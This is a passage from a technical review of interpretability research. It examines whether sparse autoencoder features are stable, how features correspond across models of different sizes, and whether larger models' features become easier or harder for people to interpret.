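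The experiments also can't show that the largest dictionary's latents are atomic, because Peng and colleagues use those latents as the atoms when they break down the latents of smaller dictionaries. A dictionary ten times as large might split those atoms too.

The other main limitation is that Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, which may have a simpler structure than the activations of a language model's internal layers. Most dictionaries, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, are trained on these internal activations, one token at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

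### Different random starts and different amounts of data

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of the same size on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, and the dictionaries shared only 30 per cent of their latents. If the model had one correct set of features, they should have found roughly the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a partial explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues (2026). The latents that change from one random start to another contribute little to reconstruction, and as a group they span much the same space each time. The dictionaries may therefore capture the same information but divide it into different latents.

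Dictionaries could also disagree because they were trained on too little data. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as recovered if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of recovered latents rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28 to 41 to 47 per cent.

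More data helps, but more than half the latents were still unmatched at 50 million tokens, even though reconstruction was already close to that of the full dictionary. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found a stable set of features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, only one set of latents is best. If several sets are equally good, more data may not make the dictionaries converge.

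Comparing two dictionaries, each trained on 500 million tokens from a different random start, would show how much they still disagree when data is plentiful. The existing comparison may understate the disagreement. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries began from the same random weights, which would make them more alike.

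### Features that can take any number of latents

A feature that varies continuously has no natural number of latents. For example, Michaud and colleagues' dictionaries divided a circle into arcs. Such a curve, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, is called a feature manifold.

We can work out how much each extra latent helps. Suppose the circle has radius 1, *n* latents point to evenly spaced places on it, and only the nearest one is active. The average squared error is then about

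(π/n)²/3 ≈ 3.3/n²

The error is 0.05 for 8 latents and 0.013 for 16. It never reaches zero, so another latent always helps, but going from *n* latents to *n* + 1 reduces the error by only about 6.6/*n*³. If the circle is present on a tenth of all tokens and already has 200 latents, adding another reduces the average error as much as adding a latent for an on-or-off feature of strength 1 that occurs once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary that has latents for features this rare would therefore use only about 200 for the circle.

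Features that vary in more ways can take up far more latents. If a feature has *D* independent ways to vary, its error with *n* latents falls roughly as n^(−2/D). For D = 10, doubling the number of latents reduces the error by only 13 per cent, so there are still small gains from adding more. New latents can either divide this feature further or represent rare features. If the frequency of feature *i* falls as i^−(1+α), the continuous feature eventually takes nearly all new latents when 2/D is less than α. With α = 0.5, this happens when D is greater than 4. The same trade-off explains why most latents subdivided a single feature in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues.

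Sparsity also affects whether a dictionary divides a circle into arcs. If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to describe every point on the circle exactly, provided the encoder finds the right combination. Dividing the circle into arcs is sparser because each point needs only one active latent. Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with atomic features, and report that small sets of latents reproduce the curved structure of dates and colours in their embedding models.

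A model of 3D shapes gives a practical example of tiling, in which latents divide a continuous range between them. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. Most of the latents fired in stripes along one axis, each marking a region of space. The researchers also trained ten dictionaries of each size on different subsets of the data, rotated them to align their directions, and measured how similar they were. Similarity fell as the dictionaries grew. The researchers suspect this is because the same space can be tiled in many ways.

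That explanation is plausible, but the measurement doesn't support it. A rotation can partly align any two lists of directions, even unrelated ones, and it works better for short lists than for long ones. For *n* random directions in *d* dimensions, paired arbitrarily, the best rotation gives an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 × √(d/n). Dora-VAE's activations have 64 dimensions, which gives these values:

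| Latents | Similarity reported by Miao and colleagues | Expected for unrelated random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 512 | 0.29–0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The reported similarities are almost exactly those expected by chance. Miao and colleagues do not describe how they paired the latents before rotating them. If the pairing was arbitrary, two dictionaries with identical latents in a different order could score equally low. The fall from 0.42 to 0.21 is therefore not good evidence that larger dictionaries are less reproducible.

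### Which results conflict

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compare dictionaries in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues report the share of a small dictionary's latents that persist in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues report how many of a larger dictionary's latents are missing from a smaller one. If 71 per cent of 4,096 latents persist in a dictionary of 131,072, they account for only about 2 per cent of the larger dictionary, so most of its latents can be new even though most of the smaller dictionary's latents persist.

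The cut-off for a match also affects the results. In the Gemini dictionary of 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent is a mixture of the broad "a" feature and the narrow "ab" feature. The proportions that Peng and colleagues give imply that its similarity to the broad latent in the dictionary of 512 is roughly 0.4. They regard it as a product of splitting, but it would count as novel in the stitching test with a cut-off of 0.7. Both descriptions are reasonable because the latent reuses an old direction and adds information about a narrower concept, so the two categories often overlap.

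Persistence also doesn't rule out absorption. The broad "a" latent at size 2,048 points in nearly the same direction as the one at size 131,072 (similarity of about 0.9), so it counts as a match. Yet it fires on only 24 per cent of "ab" inputs. The figure of about 70 per cent therefore measures shared directions, and fewer latents than that also fire on the same texts.

Sparsity explains much of the remaining difference. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary had 128 times as many latents as their smallest, but the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 128 over a 256-fold increase in size. Training favors combining features more strongly when only a few latents can be active at a time, so it isn't surprising that Leask and colleagues found more composite latents. Chanin and colleagues also saw more splitting in sparser dictionaries.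 Together, these results suggest that size alone is not the main cause.

The results from different random starts are harder to reconcile with the atomic theory. Under the theory, two dictionaries may learn different rare features but should learn the same common ones. Agreement of 30 per cent in a large dictionary is compatible with this only if most of its latents represent features too rare to recover reliably, or if *k* was wrong. Researchers could test the theory by training dictionaries of several sizes on an internal layer of a language model, with several random starts and values of *k*. If the theory is right, the common latents should recur across starts, and the number that recur should rise with dictionary size.

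Sparsity could also distort comparisons between models. If a larger model has more features active at once than a smaller one, using the same *k* for both could make broad concepts appear to split or develop gaps in the larger model, even if it represents them just as cleanly.

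## Matching features between models of different sizes

To find out whether a larger model keeps the features of a smaller one, researchers have to work out which latents in the two models' dictionaries correspond. They can't match latents by position because the order in each dictionary is arbitrary. Latent 500 may respond to French text in one dictionary and to brackets in the other.

Comparing directions number by number doesn't work either. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B a width of 3,584, so we can't take the dot product of a direction in one with a direction in the other. Equal widths would hardly help. In principle, we could rotate all the activations in a network's residual stream and adjust the weights to keep the outputs the same, and every feature would then point in a new direction. Nothing in training makes two networks that start from different random weights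 settle on the same rotation, so the same feature will usually have nearly perpendicular directions in the two.

### Pairing latents by what they respond to

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the problem of order by running the same text through both models and comparing when the latents fire. If aᵢ is the list of activations of latent *i* in the first dictionary, and bⱼ the list for latent *j* in the second, then

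partner of i = the j with the highest correlation between aᵢ and bⱼ

Suppose a small model's dictionary has two latents, a large model's has three, and the correlations are these:

| | Large: "dog" | Large: "puppy" | Large: "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: "dog" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small: "pet" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

Many-to-one pairing matches both of the small model's latents to "dog". One common form of one-to-one pairing matches the two latents with the highest correlation, removes them from the pool, and repeats. This pairs "dog" with "dog", then "pet" with "puppy", whose correlation is only 0.4. Neither rule requires a high correlation. If we started from the large model instead, many-to-one pairing would give even "rain" a partner.

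Lan and colleagues therefore removed latents that fired most strongly on punctuation, spaces or padding. For their main results, they also removed many-to-one pairings. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 7 of Pythia-160M, whose dictionaries had 32,768 latents each, 16,326 pairs remained after the first filter and 6,762 (21 per cent of the dictionary) after both. Across all the layer pairs they list, this share ranged from 6 to 23 per cent. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, two models of similar size, it ranged from 8 to 28 per cent.

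When two dictionaries of equal size are paired one to one, both always have the same number of latents left over, so counting these latents can't show whether the larger model has additional features.

### Comparing whole sets of directions

After pairing the latents, researchers can test whether the two sets of directions are arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues put each set in a table, with one row per pair, and compare the tables using two measures that rotation does not affect.

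Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its main directions of variation. It then finds a weighted sum of the first table's columns and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It repeats this for further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to give a score. The score is 1 if a linear transformation turns one reduced table exactly into the other.

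Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between latents in one model with the distances between the corresponding latents in another. Suppose the distances in the small model are 0.6 between "king" and "queen", 1.3 between "king" and "rain", and 1.4 between "queen" and "rain". If the distances in the large model are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3, their order is the same and the rank correlation is 1. RSA is stricter than SVCCA in one respect, because a linear transformation, which SVCCA allows, can stretch the space and change which latents are close together.

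As a baseline, the researchers shuffle the pairs and compute the scores again, because SVCCA's weighted sums can fit by chance when there are few pairs. Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M. The 228 latents related to time scored 0.59, compared with 0.05 when shuffled, and the 24 latents related to emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15. Scores for countries, nature and roles such as "king" were also well above their baselines.

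A shuffled baseline is easy to beat, and beating it shows only that the pairing contains real information, not that the two models have nearly the same features. A more demanding comparison is the score between two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts. Lan and colleagues got an SVCCA score of 0.94 for two such dictionaries on a one-layer model trained on children's stories.

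### Gemma 2 at two sizes

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which differ about fourfold in size. The table gives their results for one-to-one pairing:

| Layers compared | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair (SVCCA: layer 14 of the 2B model, layer 19 of the 9B) | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Other middle layers | 0.64–0.71 | 0.15–0.20 |
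| Early layers | about 0.35 | below 0.08 |

Shuffled pairs had average SVCCA scores between 0.005 and 0.034. Many-to-one pairing lowered the best SVCCA score slightly, to 0.69. The two best-matching layers were near the middle of their models, at about 54 and 45 per cent of the depth.

The low RSA scores may reflect real differences in how the models arrange their latents, but they may also reflect a weakness of the measure. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so most distances between latents are nearly equal, and small errors can change their order.

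Unlike the SVCCA scores, the activation correlations were highest between early layers and between late ones, including layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger. Latents in these layers evidently fire on much the same tokens in both models, although their directions are arranged less similarly. Whether the models share more features in their middle layers therefore depends on the measure.

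Some results for groups of concepts are also hard to interpret. A combined set of latents for countries and people scored 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13, while a set for nature and people scored 0.63. Son and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to group countries with people. However, Son and colleagues compared layer 10 with layer 19 for countries and people, and layer 10 with layer 10 for nature and people, so the choice of layers could also explain the difference.

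A high SVCCA score means only that some linear transformation relates the two models' feature directions, and a tool developed on the smaller model would need that transformation to work on the larger one. The score therefore doesn't support Son and colleagues' conclusion that researchers can develop interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. Google also trained both models to imitate the predictions of a still larger model, which may have made their features more alike.

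### Crosscoders and their bias

A crosscoder avoids pairing altogether by learning one dictionary for both models. On each token it computes a single list of latent activations *f* from the two models' activations together. Each latent has one direction for the small model and another for the large one:

reconstruction for the small model = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

reconstruction for the large model = f₁l₁ + f₂l₂ + f₃l₃ + …

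Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors while keeping only a few latents active. The length of a latent's direction in each model then indicates how much that model uses it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, summarise this by the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖lᵢ‖ / (‖sᵢ‖ + ‖lᵢ‖)

If the lengths are 0.5 in both models, R is 0.5 and the latent counts as shared. Lengths of 0.1 in the small model and 0.9 in the large one give R = 0.9, which suggests that the latent belongs mostly to the large model.

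The training objective favours shared latents, because a latent for a feature that both models have reduces the error for both models instead of one. If the dictionary is too small for all the features, a feature that exists only in the large model must be roughly twice as common as an equally strong shared feature to get a latent. This bias is especially harmful when comparing models of different sizes, because the features we most want to find in the larger model are probably rare.

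Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5 per cent were exclusive to each of two simulated models. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. To address this, they reserved some latents for each model by fixing the length of those latents' directions in the other model at zero. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts, particularly when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, meaning reserved latents that represented a shared concept or no concept.

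They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive to Llama. When they reserved some latents for each model, they found a Llama latent for claims of American superiority and several Qwen latents for Chinese government positions. To test whether a latent was exclusive, they used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model, then compared the effects of adding it to each model's activations. The effects failed to carry over for more of the reserved latents than of the standard crosscoder's latents.

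Reserving latents is useful for finding differences but not for counting them, because the researcher decides how many latents each model gets and training will fill however many there are. A comparison of model sizes would be informative if it measured the share of reserved latents that pass the translation test in the larger model and in the smaller one.

### A small model and its larger teachers

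*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) gives the most direct crosscoder evidence on models of two sizes, although its subject is what a 1.5-billion-parameter student model learns when a teacher model scores the text the student writes. Each crosscoder covered the student before this training, the student afterwards, and the teacher.

They measured the length of a direction by summing the absolute values of its entries. This sum grows with width, so they divided it by the square root of the width. Without this correction, a latent used equally by models of width 1,536 and 3,584 would appear to belong 60 per cent to the wider model. A model "dominates" a latent if its direction accounts for more than half of the total corrected length across the three models.

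Two teachers with 7 billion parameters each dominated 42 and 30 latents, and a teacher the same size as the student dominated none. On the latents that the larger teachers dominated, the student had a share of about 0.19 before training and about 0.19 after it, which leaves 0.62 for the teacher.

Yu and colleagues found almost no features specific to the 7-billion-parameter models, but the bias towards shared latents probably lowered the counts, since they reserved no latents for the teacher. The criterion is also strict because the two versions of the student are nearly identical, so the teacher dominates only if its direction is more than twice as long as the student's. The result is good evidence that a small and a large model from closely related families share many frequent features, but weak evidence that the larger one adds few.

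### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A crosscoder can also class a latent as shared because its directions in the two models have similar lengths, even if those directions represent different things. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture of experts, each with five layers, on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. The mixture of experts has more parameters in total, but both models use the same number of parameters on each token. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero.

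Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders overestimate how much the models have in common. Standard crosscoders do have this bias, but the similarity between a latent's directions in the two models isn't good evidence for it. The models were trained independently from scratch, so even a perfectly shared feature should have nearly perpendicular directions in them. To tell real sharing from accidental pairing, one would have to check what the latent does in each model, or use a linear map to translate one model's direction into the other's space before comparing them.

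Their own remedy was to reserve some latents for shared features instead of exclusive ones. Each reserved latent has a single direction that both models must use. The resulting crosscoder had 18,940 latents that counted as shared, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture. The mixture therefore had fewer latents of its own despite having more parameters in total, though this result comes from one pair of very small models.

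Some of the other "shared" latents in this crosscoder pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. The remedy could have caused this. Suppose a feature has direction *a* in the dense model and *b* in the mixture. A reserved latent can only represent it with a compromise direction, such as (a + b)/2. A second latent can correct this by adding (a − b)/2 in the dense model and the opposite, (b − a)/2, in the mixture. The two latents then sum to the correct direction in each model, but both count as shared even though they represent one feature. If this happened often, the count of shared latents overstates the number of shared features.

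### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared dictionary that can encode one model's activations without the others, which a standard crosscoder isn't designed to do. The dictionary was trained on four models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for a common set of 32,768 latents. Half of the training steps select the active latents using the models jointly, and the other half use a single model. Training also requires one model's latent activations to reconstruct the other models' activations.

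The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate dictionaries for the four models. When the 128 latents for a token were selected separately for each model, about 59 were the same in all four. For the median latent, about 31 of the 50 positions in the text where it was most active were the same in all four models.

Training directly encourages this agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement that models reconstruct each other cut the overlap in top positions from 20 out of 50 to 10. The figures therefore show that the models can share a dictionary with little loss of accuracy, but not that they would have learned the same latents separately.

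A better test is to freeze the dictionary and fit only an encoder and decoder for a new model. Ognev and colleagues did this for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another laboratory, and the frozen dictionary reconstructed its activations as well as the model's own dictionary did. But the shared latents affected the models' outputs somewhat differently, and scores for each latent's effect had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

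All of these models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test the effect of size. But it shows that a small sample can make latents look specific to one model when they aren't. The researchers classed a latent as specific if only one model selected it on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens. Of the latents that looked specific on a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22 per cent still did on 100,000. Another 36 per cent were shared, and the remaining 42 per cent fell below the threshold in every model. By contrast, 92 per cent of the latents shared by all four models on the smaller sample were still shared by all four on the larger one.

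### Carrying a feature from one model to another

If two models have the same feature, we should be able to translate its direction from one into the other. The simplest way is to run the same texts through both models and find the matrix *T* that minimises

Σ ‖T · h_small − h_large‖²

where h_small and h_large are the activations on the same piece of text. A feature with direction *d* in the small model should then have direction *Td* in the large one. A matrix from 2,304 to 3,584 dimensions can reach at most 2,304 of them, so this map can test whether the large model keeps the small one's features, but it can't find all the features the large model has added.

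Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect several models to a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it, and all models share two small networks that adjust the common coordinates. They trained the maps and networks on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then froze the space and added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only its two maps.

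They tested the connection by taking a text's activation from one model and finding the nearest of 3,600 activations from another. When OLMo was one of the two models, the nearest activation came from the same text in more than 99 per cent of cases. On a harder collection with many similar texts, this fell to between 61 and 69 per cent. Probes trained in the common space on the four smaller models also worked on OLMo. On average, these probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96 per cent of the time, about as often as on the original models, though a probe for bias did noticeably worse. Concepts such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment can therefore be read along corresponding directions in models of different sizes.

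A round trip through the common space preserved 73 per cent of the variance for OLMo, compared with about 97 per cent or more for each of the smaller models when it was the one added. Kim and colleagues first rescale the activations so that every direction has roughly equal variance. OLMo's width is 4,096, so a space of 3,072 dimensions can hold only about 75 per cent of that variance, whatever the activations contain. This limit accounts for most of OLMo's loss, so the loss is not good evidence that OLMo has features the smaller models lack.

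The researchers also selected the models, keeping a candidate only if a linear map to Llama-3.2-3B found the right text among 4,096 options more than half the time. Every candidate scored at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent. The high overlap applies to compatible models, and a larger model isn't automatically compatible with a smaller one.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes a way to compare latents across a much wider gap in model size without fitting a map. It covers diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, with 124 million, 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The method scores a latent's direction against every token in the vocabulary, then compares the scores over the roughly 42,000 tokens the models share. The selectivity score for Rosetta neurons also uses the vocabulary this way, and both methods miss latents that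 act mainly through later layers.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) argues that as vision and language models get larger and their training improves, their representations become more alike. If so, large models should share more of their features with one another than small models do.

The extent of this convergence is disputed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) challenged the hypothesis in a study of models of different kinds of data. Ognev and colleagues cite that challenge and treat the hypothesis as background that their own results neither require nor establish. The candidates that failed Kim and colleagues' screening also fit poorly with a strong version of the hypothesis, although the screening did not test whether failures become rarer as models get larger.

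Work on convergence has mostly compared how models arrange inputs, such as which texts lie close together. Two models can agree on this and still differ in many rare features, because a feature that is active on one text in a million hardly affects the distances between the other texts. Studies that match latents between models don't show whether features converge with size either. Lan and colleagues explicitly make no claim about convergence, and Son and colleagues compared only one pair of sizes, despite their title. Testing for convergence would require at least two independently trained models at each of several sizes. The work on Rosetta neurons comes closest to such a test, and it found that the number of matches rose with model size while their share of all neurons fell.

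### Whether larger models keep old features and add new ones

There is fairly good evidence that larger models keep many of the smaller models' features. Latents in models of different sizes fire on the same text, their directions correspond far better than chance, and probes trained on models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters transfer to one with 7 billion. This evidence mostly concerns frequent features and models from the same or compatible families whose sizes differ by a factor of about two to five.

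That larger models also add features is plausible from the probing results, but matching has hardly tested it. An unmatched latent in the larger model has several possible explanations besides a new feature:

- The smaller model has the feature, but its dictionary has no latent for it, as can happen even between two dictionaries for the same model.
- The larger model's dictionary has split a concept that the smaller model's dictionary covers with one latent.
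- The smaller model represents the feature at a different depth from the layer under comparison.
- The text contains too few examples to establish a match.

Researchers could rule out some of these by training a linear probe on the smaller model's activations to predict when the unmatched latent fires. If the probe succeeds at some layer, the smaller model has the information and the dictionary missed it. If it fails at every layer despite plenty of examples, the feature is probably either new in the larger model or too faint in the smaller one for the probe to detect. Running the same test in the other direction would show which features a larger model has lost. The two Gemma models that Son and colleagues used would be a convenient place to start, since both have public dictionaries.

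## Whether features become easier or harder to interpret

A larger model may keep a smaller model's features and add new ones, but people may or may not be able to understand them. Researcher Chris Olah has suggested that interpretability first falls and later rises as models become more capable.

### The valley of confused abstractions

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) presents Olah's idea as a curve of interpretability against model capability. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand because each input has one coefficient. Somewhat more capable models are much harder to understand. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly fit. This dip in the curve is called the "valley of confused abstractions". As models improve further,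 their concepts become crisper. Beyond about human-level performance, Olah expects concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger suspects that this final decline in interpretability would disappear if AI helped people interpret the models.

Olah puts little weight on the curve. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he writes that he drew it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He based it on informal impressions of image models. He found networks that read handwritten digits easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Large convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, were perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was clearer, and InceptionV1 was clearer still.

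These models differ in more than capability, and Olah lists several other explanations. Models for simple data may overfit, memorising quirks of their training examples, and a harder dataset would reduce this. Later models may have less superposition, in some cases because they have more neurons. Overfitting could also cause superposition, since a feature that detects one memorised case is very sparse. The pattern may also be specific to vision, and Olah suspects a mixture of explanations.

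Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the valley exists in language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might be on the easy left-hand end of the curve, with today's large models still in the valley. That is possible, but it makes the conjecture hard to test, because any decline in interpretability fits the curve if a rise could still follow. Olah agrees that language is different, and thinks superposition is the main influence there because features of language seem to be much sparser than features of images.

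Another commenter distinguishes the share of a model's abilities that people understand from the number they understand. People might understand nearly all of a tiny transformer's few abilities. If they understood only a tenth of the abilities of a model with a hundred times as many, they would understand a smaller share but about ten times as many abilities.

### Matching images to neurons

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people find the neurons of larger image models easier to understand. It compared nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. For convolutional networks, it treated each channel (one detector applied across the whole image) as a neuron.

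In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that hardly activated it. The participant then chose which of two new images strongly activated the neuron, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen neurons per model, with 30 people for each neuron. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

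Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than the smallest one, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million didn't help either. When the researchers replaced the example images with synthetic ones, generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, participants scored lower on every model tested this way, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate classifiers.

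The range of sizes is only 13-fold, and the models also differ in design and training, so the comparison could have missed an effect of size. The task was also easy, because the new images came from the extremes of each neuron's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two models with less extreme images, scores fell sharply, even with images at the 99th percentile of activation. Participants evidently understood what activated a neuron most but not how it behaved in general. Two models with equal scores on the easy task could therefore differ greatly in the rest of their neurons' behaviour.

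Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task, which is that participants can succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new images, the other must be the answer. As a control, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which reveal little about the neuron. Participants were still right 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32.

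In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But the usual correction for guessing also divides by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which is larger for ViT-B/32. This gives 0.23/0.40 = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 = 0.57 for ViT-B/32, so the two models are practically equal. The finding of no clear difference therefore still holds, but the control shows that we shouldn't rank models by gaps of a few points.

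### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, using two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a latent, a heat map for each showing where the latent fired, and one synthetic image.

In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the latent to fire in a new image. The score compares the response at that location with the rest of the image, giving 50 for an average response and 100 for the strongest. Suppose the average response exceeds the response at 70 per cent of locations, and the response at the clicked location exceeds that at 85 per cent. The click ranks halfway between the average and the strongest response, so it scores 75.

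In the naming task, participants described the latent in a few words. Colin and colleagues measured how plausible each description was by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare it with the image regions where the latent fired most. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. They also measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same latent agreed. The results rest on about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

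| Model | Trained on | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

The last four are foundation models, general-purpose models trained on large collections of data. All four scored below ViT-B, an older kind of model of the same size, on all three measures. Since the sizes match, the gap is evidence about training rather than scale. Part of it may be due to how Colin and colleagues chose the latents. They picked those that mattered most for classifying images from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, which could favour models trained on labels.

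Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 came last in pointing and agreement. People's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well they understand a model's features.

Colin and colleagues report that interpretability does not correlate with performance in classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. Their six models are too few to support this conclusion, because a correlation in a sample that small has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlations for the first two tasks were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. The relation may also vary by task. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) found that an image model was more accurate on inputs that activated its more explainable neurons, while a model that classified whether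 one sentence follows from another was less accurate on such inputs.

The best predictor of success was locality, meaning how much a latent's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Its correlations with the three measures ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, probably because people can more easily identify what a latent responds to when it fires only on a dog's snout than when it fires on half the scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 in pointing.

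Models that matched people on broad similarity (for example, whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass) also tended to score higher. The correlation was about 0.85 on one dataset, but 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant on another. Matching people on fine visual detail did not predict the scores. Colin and colleagues tried many possible predictors on only six models, so these findings should be tested on more models.

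### Explanations written and scored by language models

Studies with people are too expensive to cover whole models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. A language model then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

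Explanation scores were mostly low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability* that scores "plummet" as the explained model gets larger.

This could mean that neurons in larger models respond to more unrelated things. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on one or more concepts, each present on 1 per cent of tokens, and the explanation correctly names one of them. If the predictions match that concept perfectly, the score is 1 when the neuron responds to one concept, 0.70 when it responds to two and 0.30 when it responds to ten.

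But a weak explainer would also produce low scores. GPT-4 may fail to recognise a subtle concept in the examples, or the predicting model may fail to work out where a correct explanation applies. If larger models represent more such concepts, scores will fall even if every neuron responds to only one concept. OpenAI reports that more capable explainers raised the average score, and that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. To measure the explainer's effect on the decline, researchers would have to repeat the comparison of model sizes with several explainers. If scores fell less steeply with stronger ones, the explainer would account for at least part of the decline.

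Depth may also matter. OpenAI suggests that scores fall in larger models because later layers are harder to explain. *N2G* (2023) found a similar drop in later layers within a six-layer model. It used graphs built from the text that most activates each neuron, rather than explanations by GPT-4. GPT-4's weaknesses therefore don't fully account for the difficulty of later layers, although short summaries of any kind may suit early layers better.

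A layer whose neurons score low can still contain explainable features. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to explain, and found directions that scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. These directions are not typical, because they were optimised for a high score, but they show that the layer contains units that are much easier to explain than its neurons.

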